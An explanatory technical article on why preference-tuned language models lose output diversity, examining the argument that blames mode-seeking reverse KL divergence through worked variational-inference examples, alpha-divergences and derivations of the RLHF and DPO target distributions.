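# Mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences and the loss of output diversity in aligned language models

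## Model tuning, the two KL divergences and the argument that blames reverse KL

Diversity collapse is a drop in the variety of a language model's answers to the same prompt after developers tune it to follow instructions and please users. Many people call it mode collapse, after a similar failure in other generative models. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* lists odd symptoms, such as models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry or cannot generate random numbers.

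A popular explanation for the loss of diversity comes from variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. The standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be taken in two directions, "forward" and "reverse". Minimising the forward KL tends to give an approximation that spreads over everything in the original, while minimising the reverse KL tends to give one that settles on a part of it. According to this explanation, tuning a language model on human preferences minimises the reverse KL, so the model settles on a few kinds of answer.

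### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer $y$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_j \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

For any one prompt, the model is a probability distribution over answers, and each new request draws a fresh sample from it. Researchers call the model in training the policy, which is why it is written as $\pi$. A cluster of probable answers in the distribution is called a mode. For the prompt "write a poem about the sea", the distribution might have one mode of rhymed quatrains, another of haiku and a third of free verse, with very little probability on anything in between.

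Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to make a huge body of existing text as probable as possible. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

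Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers collect prompts with good answers from human experts or a stronger model, then train on them with the same next-token objective, so the model learns to imitate those answers.

Good demonstrations are expensive, and comparisons are usually cheaper. So the next step is to show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then has the policy generate answers and shifts its probabilities towards those that score well:

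$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalises moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model. The regularisation strength $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight, and a small $\beta$ lets the reward dominate. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

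Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Its inventors solved the RLHF objective on paper and used the solution to rewrite the reward as a ratio of policy to reference. That leaves a loss which developers can compute straight from the pairs, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer, $y_l$ as the rejected one and $\sigma$ as the logistic function:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

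In its basic form DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and the policy generates nothing along the way.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a checker, such as a set of tests for a program or a known answer to a mathematics problem. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The dominant algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer against the group's average. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that some researchers drop the KL penalty in RLVR because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

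A leading model in 2026 goes through several of these stages, often more than once. Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train nine or more specialist models by SFT and reinforcement learning, then distil them into one.

How varied the answers look also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that users or developers choose after training. Sampling at temperature $T$ means raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01.

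For tasks with checkable answers, the usual stand-in for diversity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The two can move in opposite directions. A model that solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3 per attempt has a pass@1 of 30%, and in 64 attempts it will almost certainly solve all ten. A second model that solves six of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the other four has a pass@1 of 54%, but a pass@64 of only 60%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call it a paradox of RLVR that pass@1 rises consistently while pass@k often stalls or drops below that of the base model.

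### The two directions of KL divergence

Let $p$ be the target distribution, meaning the distribution over answers that a training objective would produce if training solved it perfectly. The forward KL averages over the target, and the reverse KL averages over the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

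Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They are not equal in general. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the target is $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and the policy is $\pi = (0.9, 0.1)$. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

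The gap widens as the policy gives up on the second answer:

| Policy $\pi$ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | infinite | 0.69 |

If the policy drops half of the target, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Reverse KL weights each term in its sum by the policy's probability, so an answer that the policy never gives adds nothing.

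Reverse KL is severe about the opposite error. Add a third answer that the target never produces, so that $p = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and let the policy be $(0.45, 0.45, 0.1)$. Now the forward KL is a mild 0.11 and the reverse KL is infinite. Hence the usual labels: reverse KL is mode-seeking, because it favours fitting some modes well and leaving others out, and forward KL is mass-covering, because it favours giving probability to every mode even at the price of some bad answers. (Both belong to a larger family, the alpha-divergences, which also contains everything in between.)

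Authors use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently. Lambert calls the RLHF penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ a reverse KL, while Zeng and colleagues call the same expression "forward". The important distinction is which distribution the average is taken over.

SFT minimises the forward KL from the demonstrator's distribution $p$ to the policy $\pi$. The logarithm in $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ splits into $\log p(y)$, which does not depend on the policy, and $-\log \pi(y)$, which is the SFT loss when averaged over the demonstrations. For RLHF, Lambert derives that maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the reference model's distribution reweighted towards answers with high reward.

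### The argument

Spelled out in full, the explanation has four premises.

1. Preference tuning minimises the reverse KL from the policy to some target distribution.
2. That target is diverse: it gives substantial probability to many different kinds of good answer.
3. A policy that minimises reverse KL to a diverse target drops some of the target's modes.
4. The loss of variety that people observe arises at the preference-tuning stage, and not earlier.

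Conclusion: reverse KL causes the loss of diversity.

Corollary: forward KL to the same target would prevent it.

"Preference tuning" is necessarily a loose term here because it covers RLHF, DPO and also RLVR, where the only preference is for correct answers.

Short versions of the argument often include only the premises that tuning uses reverse KL and that reverse KL is mode-seeking, but the conclusion also needs the other two. If the target had only one mode, a perfect fit would be narrow with either divergence. And if the variety had already gone by the end of SFT, reverse KL would have little left to remove.

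In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the bluntest recent statement of the argument against reverse KL. They write that the collapse they see under GRPO "stems from reverse KL minimization's mode-seeking behavior", and they call it a direct consequence of the objective rather than an artefact of implementation. They also argue that forward KL would prevent the collapse by forcing the policy to cover every mode of the target. Exact forward KL is impractical because it requires samples from the target, which nobody can obtain. Even a travelling-salesman problem with 20 cities has around $10^{18}$ tours. Their method therefore builds a small target from each group of sampled answers, giving more weight to those that earn more reward, and pulls the policy towards that target.

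Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also blame reverse KL, but they specify the target more carefully. Their target is the base model with all incorrect answers filtered out, so that the correct ones keep their relative probabilities. This target is diverse whenever the base model's correct answers are, and Kruszewski and colleagues hold that reverse KL sacrifices diversity even when the target captures it well. The target in *Beyond Mode Collapse* instead weights answers by reward alone, and in the limit that Li and colleagues take to describe GRPO, it shrinks to the single answer with the highest reward. The two groups therefore agree that reverse KL is to blame, but not on what the policy should match, which is the subject of premise 2.

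Dymetman, also a co-author of *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, limits premise 3 to cases where the model cannot represent the target exactly, which he considers usual in practice. In his account, lowering $\beta$ in these cases makes the policy collapse towards a handful of correct answers instead of covering the full filtered set.

Li, Zhou and colleagues instead name the reverse-KL penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ as "a primary cause" of the problem, and the modes at stake are those of the reference model. They propose replacing it with a mass-covering penalty so that the policy retains what the reference model could already do. In their view, deleting the penalty would not solve the problem, because nothing would then hold the policy to its old range. This claim differs from the one about the target, but the two are easy to confuse because both can be summarised as "RLHF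 uses reverse KL".

Some people accept that reverse KL is mode-seeking and consider this an advantage. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the reverse KL in RLHF and DPO as mode-seeking, notes that such objectives often perform better, and proposes a more strongly mode-seeking version of DPO.

### What depends on the answer

If the argument that blames reverse KL is sound, developers can restore diversity fairly easily by changing one term in the loss function while keeping their data and rewards. But if one of its premises is false, this change may achieve little, and developers should instead work on the reward, the demonstrations or how they collect preferences.

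The harm from lost diversity is easiest to see in repeated sampling, a common method for hard problems in which a model generates many answers and a checker or a vote picks one. This works only if the answers differ. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) argues for preserving alternatives because selection needs several viable proposals to choose from. Kruszewski and colleagues work with Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically, where a model may be able to prove a hard theorem only with a derivation it rarely produces. *Generative AI mode collapse* claims that raising the temperature, the obvious way to recover rare answers, stops working on collapsed models, whose samples are much the same at every setting.

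The loss is harder to notice in creative work because it isn't visible in any single piece. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. It also cites a study by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less diverse content. Readers of the whole collection may therefore be worse off even if each writer benefits. Scientific brainstorming also needs varied ideas, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests its diversity-preserving training method on both scientific ideation and creative writing.

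Loss of diversity also matters for questions on which people disagree. Social scientists have tried using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, but *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that tuned models lose the ability to simulate a diverse population. A thousand samples from such a model would mostly repeat the answers of a few respondents. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) is about the related loss of "in-context steerability across diverse perspectives", which is roughly how far a prompt can move a model from its default viewpoint to someone else's. When a model gives the majority view by default, losing this steerability makes it harder for users to get a minority view by asking for it.

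## What each divergence preserves when a model cannot match its target

Premise 3 of the argument, that a policy minimising reverse KL drops some of its target's modes, comes from variational inference. The effect is real there and follows from a few lines of algebra, but the derivation requires the condition that Dymetman attaches to the premise, which is that the approximation comes from a family of distributions too limited to contain the target.

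### The best member of a limited family

Variational inference is for distributions that people can write down but cannot compute with. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe it as a search. A statistician picks a family $\mathcal{F}$ of manageable distributions and looks for the member $q$ that is closest to the target $p$, where "closest" usually means having the smallest reverse KL:

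$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The letter $q$ is customary in this literature. In language-model training the policy $\pi$ takes its place.

The target is usually a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over a model's unknown quantities given the data. Computing it exactly can be infeasible even for simple models. For instance, a model that sorts $n$ data points into $K$ clusters requires a sum over $K^n$ possible assignments. The most common choice for $\mathcal{F}$ is the mean-field family, which treats every unknown as independent of the others, so that $q(z) = \prod_i q_i(z_i)$.

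Reverse KL owes its popularity here mostly to convenience. Typically the statistician knows the target only up to a constant, $p(z) = \tilde p(z)/Z$, where $\tilde p$ is easy to evaluate and $Z$ is not. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \tilde p(z)] + \log Z$$

The unknown $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, so it drops out of the minimisation. Both averages are over $q$, which is chosen to be easy to sample from. Forward KL needs averages over the intractable distribution $p$.

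In the earlier examples with two and three answers, one KL or the other became infinite because the ratio in its logarithm had a zero denominator. Reverse KL is called zero-forcing because it is finite only if the model assigns zero probability everywhere the target does. Forward KL is called zero-avoiding because it is finite only if the model assigns positive probability everywhere the target does. The textbook *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) calls minimising reverse KL the I-projection and minimising forward KL the M-projection. Other authors use "exclusive" for reverse KL and "inclusive" for forward KL.

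Zero-forcing only prevents a model from putting probability where the target has none. The fitted model loses a mode when no model in its family can cover that mode without also putting probability on the empty regions around it.

### One Gaussian for two peaks

Let the target be an equal mixture of two Gaussians, $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, and let the family be all single Gaussians $N(m, s^2)$.

For forward KL, the only part that depends on the fit is

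$$-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(x)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(x-m)^2]}{2s^2}$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $m$ equal to the target's mean and $s^2$ equal to its variance. The target's mean is 0. Its variance is the sum of 1, from the spread within each component, and $3^2 = 9$, from the distance between each centre and the overall mean, so the best fit is $N(0, 10)$. This fit covers both of the target's peaks, and its own peak is in the valley between them. At $x = 0$ its density is about 28 times the target's. About a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where the target puts 2.3% of its probability.

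The best fit under reverse KL is very close to one of the two components. Around $x = 3$, the target's density is almost exactly half that of $N(3,1)$, so the log-ratio of fit to target is close to $\ln 2$ wherever the fit has appreciable density. The divergence is therefore just under $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

| Fit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 10)$ | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| $N(3, 1)$ | 8.31 | 0.69 |

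The two fits differ widely in forward KL but only by about 0.25 in reverse KL. With centres at $\pm m$, the best forward KL is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+m^2) - \ln 2$, which grows without limit as the peaks move apart, while the reverse KL of a single component never exceeds $\ln 2$, however far away the other peak is.

The calculation is exact when the components do not overlap at all. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, states it for any mixture of disjoint components $p_j$ with weights $w_j$. If the fit stays inside component $j$, then $p = w_j p_j$ everywhere that matters, and

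$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_j) - \log w_j$$

The penalty for keeping only a component that holds 90% of the target is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, plus a term for any mismatch with that component's shape. For a component that holds 10%, the first term is 2.30. *CoDMD* notes that nothing in the formula directly penalises the absence of the other components. The term $-\log w_j$, where $w_j$ is the kept component's weight, does so indirectly, because it would disappear if the family allowed the fit to cover the whole mixture correctly.

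### The alpha-divergences

The two KLs belong to a one-parameter family. For distributions that sum to 1, the alpha-divergence is

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \int p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x)^{1-\alpha}\, dx\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ the formula is zero divided by zero, and its limits there are the two KLs. To see this near $\alpha = 0$, write $p^\alpha q^{1-\alpha} = q\,(p/q)^\alpha \approx q\,(1 + \alpha \log (p/q))$. The integral is then about $1 - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, and reverse KL is what remains after the division. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, lists these special cases:

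| $\alpha$ | Divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | a chi-squared divergence | $\tfrac{1}{2}\int (q-p)^2/p$ |
| 0 | reverse KL | $\int q \log(q/p)$ |
| 0.5 | Hellinger | $2\int (\sqrt p - \sqrt q)^2$ |
| 1 | forward KL | $\int p \log(p/q)$ |
| 2 | the other chi-squared divergence | $\tfrac{1}{2}\int (p-q)^2/q$ |

Replacing $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$ swaps the two distributions.

*Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence* (2018) expresses the $\alpha$-divergence in terms of the average of $(p/q)^\alpha$ over $q$. The ratio $p/q$ is large where the fit $q$ falls short of the target $p$. A larger $\alpha$ gives those places more weight, so the fit covers more of the target. It also makes the objective harder to use, because the ratio's higher moments do not exist if the ratio has a heavy tail.

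Zero-forcing holds for $\alpha \le 0$ and zero-avoidance for $\alpha \ge 1$. Between 0 and 1 neither rule applies, and the divergence is finite no matter what part of the target the model misses. If the target consists of two equal, disjoint halves, and the model matches one exactly and drops the other, the divergence is $(1 - 2^{-\alpha})/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$. This is 0.69 in the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0, 1.17 at 0.5 and 5.16 at 0.9, and it goes to infinity as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

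The f-divergences are a wider family still, with the form $\int q\, f(p/q)$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Forward KL comes from $f(u) = u \log u$ and reverse KL from $f(u) = -\log u$. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians using five of these divergences. The forward-KL fit had a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83, compared with 1.58 and 1.63 for reverse KL, and the Jensen–Shannon fit was in between. Each divergence was lowest for the model fitted with it. The paper concludes that the choice of divergence strongly affects the fit when the model is misspecified, meaning that its family does not contain the true distribution.

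Minka ran the same kind of test across a wide range of $\alpha$, fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of one tall, narrow Gaussian and one short, wide one. The best fit changes smoothly with $\alpha$, with most of the change around $\alpha = 0.5$. For large negative $\alpha$, it covers only the mode with the most mass, which need not be the tallest. For large positive $\alpha$, it spreads over the whole target.

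The reason the largest mass wins is visible in the version of the formula that Minka uses, which also allows distributions that do not sum to 1:

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{\int \alpha\, p(x) + (1-\alpha)\, q(x) - p(x)^\alpha q(x)^{1-\alpha}\, dx}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

For any $\alpha$ below 1, setting $q(x) = 0$ at a point adds $p(x)/(1-\alpha)$ to the divergence. Omitting a whole region therefore adds an amount proportional to its total probability, so dropping a high but very thin spike adds little. With $0 < \alpha < 1$, the fit tends to cover several modes and omits only those far from the main mass, at a distance that depends on $\alpha$.

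Zero-forcing can also narrow a fit where there are no separate modes to choose from. Minka gives the example of a plateau made of 100 identical Gaussians in a row, and writes that the best Gaussian fit is only as wide as one of them. This is true for clearly negative $\alpha$. At $\alpha = -1$, for instance, the divergence is infinite unless the fit's variance is less than twice that of a single component. Reverse KL gives up whole regions because of valleys in the target. On a plateau, its best fit spreads over much of the width, because widening a Gaussian inside a flat region lowers the reverse KL until a noticeable part of the fit extends past the edges.

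Minka lets $q$ have any total mass because people often want to estimate the total mass of $p$, which is the unknown constant $Z$ above. He proves that the estimate never falls as $\alpha$ rises. It is at most $Z$ for $\alpha < 1$, equal to $Z$ for $\alpha = 1$ and at least $Z$ for $\alpha > 1$. A language model's probabilities always sum to 1, so it cannot underestimate the total mass in this way, and lowering the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others.

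Readers need to check how each paper numbers the family, because a claim that "larger $\alpha$ preserves diversity" can be true in one paper and backwards in another. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) puts reverse KL at $\alpha = 1$, and a large $\alpha$ is zero-forcing. *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization* (Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues, 2016), which Turner also co-wrote, follows Minka and puts reverse KL at 0. In the older numbering of the statistician Shun-ichi Amari, reverse KL is at −1 and forward KL at 1. The names "forward" and "reverse" also vary. *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) calls $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ the "reversed" KL, and *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) both flips the index and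 labels $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ "reverse".

### Two variables that must agree

Minka also has an example small enough to solve by hand. Let $x$ be 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and let $y$ always equal $x$. The target has two modes and two impossible pairs:

| | $y = 0$ | $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $x = 1$ | 0 | 3/4 |

In the approximation, $x$ and $y$ must be independent. By symmetry, each is 0 with the same probability $a$, so the pair (0, 0) has probability $a^2$, (1, 1) has $(1-a)^2$, and each impossible pair has $a(1-a)$.

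Under forward KL the task is to maximise $\tfrac14 \ln a^2 + \tfrac34 \ln (1-a)^2$, and the answer is $a = 1/4$:

| | $y = 0$ | $y = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| $x = 1$ | 3/16 | 9/16 |

Each variable taken alone has exactly the right distribution, but 3/8 of the probability goes to pairs that can never occur under the target. The larger mode is also nine times as probable as the smaller one, when it should be three times.

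Reverse KL is infinite for any $a$ strictly between 0 and 1, because the model then gives some probability to an impossible pair. If the model puts all its probability on (1, 1), the divergence is $-\ln(3/4) \approx 0.29$, and if it puts all of it on (0, 0), the divergence is $-\ln(1/4) \approx 1.39$. The best fit therefore always produces (1, 1), which avoids impossible pairs but also excludes (0, 0).

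For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, minimising the divergence means maximising

$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^{\alpha} a^{2(1-\alpha)} + \left(\tfrac34\right)^{\alpha} (1-a)^{2(1-\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1/2, the exponent $2(1-\alpha)$ is below 1. Each term then has diminishing returns, so the best choice divides the probability between the modes. At 1/2 and below, the returns no longer diminish and the heavier mode takes everything. Minka's general solution for $\alpha > 1/2$ is

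$$a = \frac{(1/4)^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)}}{(1/4)^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)} + (3/4)^{\alpha/(2\alpha-1)}}$$

It gives these values, with the total mass estimated as in his version of the formula:

| $\alpha$ | Fitted chance that $x = 0$ | Share on impossible pairs | Estimated total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 |
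| 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| towards ∞ | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.87 |

So a user who wants to keep the smaller mode has to accept some nonsense, and the amount grows as $\alpha$ rises. The threshold of 1/2 is specific to two variables. With ten binary variables that must all agree, the exponent is $10(1-\alpha)$, and only one mode survives for every $\alpha$ up to 0.9.

Minka also points out that adding $y$ to the model moves the mean-field estimate of the probability that $x = 1$ from 3/4 to 1, even though $y$ is only a copy of $x$ and adds no information about it.

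The same thing can happen with continuous variables. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, take an equal mixture of two round Gaussians, centred at $(-m,-m)$ and $(m,m)$, and fit it with a product of two one-dimensional distributions of any shape. If each factor had two peaks, the product would have four, two of them where the target has almost no mass. In their experiment at $m = 3$, the fit kept one peak, and the starting point determined which one. They prove that as the components separate along two axes, the fit's share of its mass on one component shrinks to zero. This is a property of the minimiser itself, so a better optimisation algorithm would not help.

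They also show that the choice between components can flip abruptly. Suppose the components are completely separate and the family can represent each of them perfectly. With weights of 51% and 49%, the best fit puts all its mass on the first component, and with 49% and 51% it puts all its mass on the second. If the family matches one component better than the other, the tipping point moves away from one half. In a 60/40 mixture, the best fit chooses the lighter component when the family can match it with a divergence lower by more than $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The rule that the largest mass survives therefore holds only when the family fits the competing modes about equally well.

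### Moment matching and underestimated variance

The forward-KL fit to the two peaks had the target's mean and variance, an example of moment matching. In many standard families, called exponential families, the averages of a few features determine the distribution, such as $x$ and $x^2$ for Gaussians. Minimising forward KL over such a family gives the member whose averages equal the target's. If the fit must be fully factorised but is otherwise unrestricted, minimising forward KL reproduces the target's distribution for each variable separately, as in the example with $x$ and $y$.

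Reverse KL does not match these averages, and mean-field inference is known for underestimating variances, even when the target has a single mode. Take two Gaussian variables, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9. Their joint distribution is a long, thin ridge along the diagonal. An uncorrelated fit wide enough to cover the length of the ridge would put much of its probability off the ridge, where the target has little. The fit that minimises reverse KL instead matches the diagonal of the target's inverse covariance matrix, so each variable gets a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is its variance once the other variable is known.

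Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, show that some error of this sort is unavoidable. If the target's variables are correlated, a factorised fit can get at most one of three things right: the variances, the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread. For Gaussians they also prove that the estimated variances rise steadily from reverse KL, through the divergences with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, to forward KL. Li and Turner derived a formula for the two-variable case, from which the middle row here follows:

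| Divergence | Variance of each variable (target: 1) | Determinant (target: 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 1 |

The underestimated variance results from both the objective function, which Blei and colleagues cite as the cause, and the choice of approximating family. A family that included correlated Gaussians would contain this target, and minimizing reverse KL would then recover it exactly. Blei and colleagues also note that underestimating the variance may be acceptable, depending on the task.

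### Choosing a divergence

Minka concludes from the equality example that "none of the approximations is inherently superior" and that the choice depends on which properties of the target a user wants to preserve. In one experiment, he fitted Gaussians to 210 random two-component mixtures and used each fit to estimate the probability that $x > 0$. Forward KL did best, while the mode-seeking divergences tended to put all the mass on one side of zero. But mode-seeking fits do well when the target is the posterior of a clustering model. Swapping the cluster labels doesn't change the model's predictions, so every mode has equivalent copies. A mode-seeking fit describes one copy accurately instead of spreading over all of them as a mass-covering fit does.

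Hernández-Lobato and colleagues report that an intermediate value, $\alpha = 0.5$, usually gave better predictions than either KL divergence in their regression and classification tests. They also warn that fitting a target with many modes using $\alpha \ge 1$ can put substantial probability where the target has little. When the approximating family fits the target poorly, Minka recommends a mode-seeking divergence, because describing one mode well is then the safest option. For a language model, blending two good answers may be worse than always giving the same good answer.

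The choice of divergence affects the optimum only when the family cannot match the target. If the family contains $p$, every divergence in this section has the same minimiser, $p$. Minka adds that when the family fits the target closely but not exactly, all the divergences give similar results, and the only remaining consideration is which is easiest to compute.

Enlarging the model family recovers the lost modes without changing the divergence. For the target with peaks at −3 and 3, allowing mixtures of two Gaussians lowers the minimum reverse KL from about 0.69 to 0. In Sheng and colleagues' two-dimensional example, a 45-degree rotation turns the mixture into a product of independent parts, with two peaks along one axis and a Gaussian along the other. Their enlarged family allows rotated products, so it contains the target, and minimising the same reverse KL over it recovers both modes.

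Unlike a mean-field approximation, a language model conditions each token on the earlier ones. In the equality example, it could pick $x = 0$ a quarter of the time and then copy $x$ into $y$, which reproduces the target exactly. Minimizing reverse KL would then not make it drop (0, 0). Premise 3 can still hold for such a model if it cannot represent its real target, or if training stops short of the minimum.

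## Preference tuning as matching a target distribution

The RLHF objective contains a reverse KL from the policy to the reference model, but no target distribution appears in the formula. Premise 1 is that maximising this objective nevertheless amounts to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to some target. This is a theorem for the objective as written, but only some of the algorithms that developers run follow that objective closely.

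### The target behind the RLHF objective

Leaving out the prompt, the objective is an average over the policy's own answers:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ puts everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

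The denominator is the reference model reweighted towards high reward. It does not sum to 1, but dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution, and this is the target:

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Replacing the denominator with $Z\,p(y)$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) + \beta \log Z$$

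Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy, $J$ is highest where the KL is zero, at $\pi = p$. For the same reason, $\nabla J = -\beta\, \nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, so exact gradient ascent on $J$ is gradient descent on the reverse KL to $p$, with the step size scaled by $\beta$.

The identity holds for every policy, even if the model being tuned cannot represent $p$. Tuning such a model is the same problem as variational inference, where the target distribution is known only up to a constant, here as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$.

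Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) stated this as a theorem in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They note that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal policy in 2019 without deriving it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and adds that the result was already known in control as inference, a field that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the target as the posterior.

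The reward, the reference model and $\beta$ determine this target, so developers do not choose it directly. Korbak and colleagues point out that this limits which targets developers can specify. For example, a developer might want half of all generated texts to mention women, but a reward that scores one text at a time cannot encode that requirement, or a requirement that the texts be varied.

### DPO has the same optimum but a different loss

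Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $\log Z$ cancels. Replacing $p$ with the policy then yields the DPO loss. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) lists the original DPO paper among several that state this optimum.

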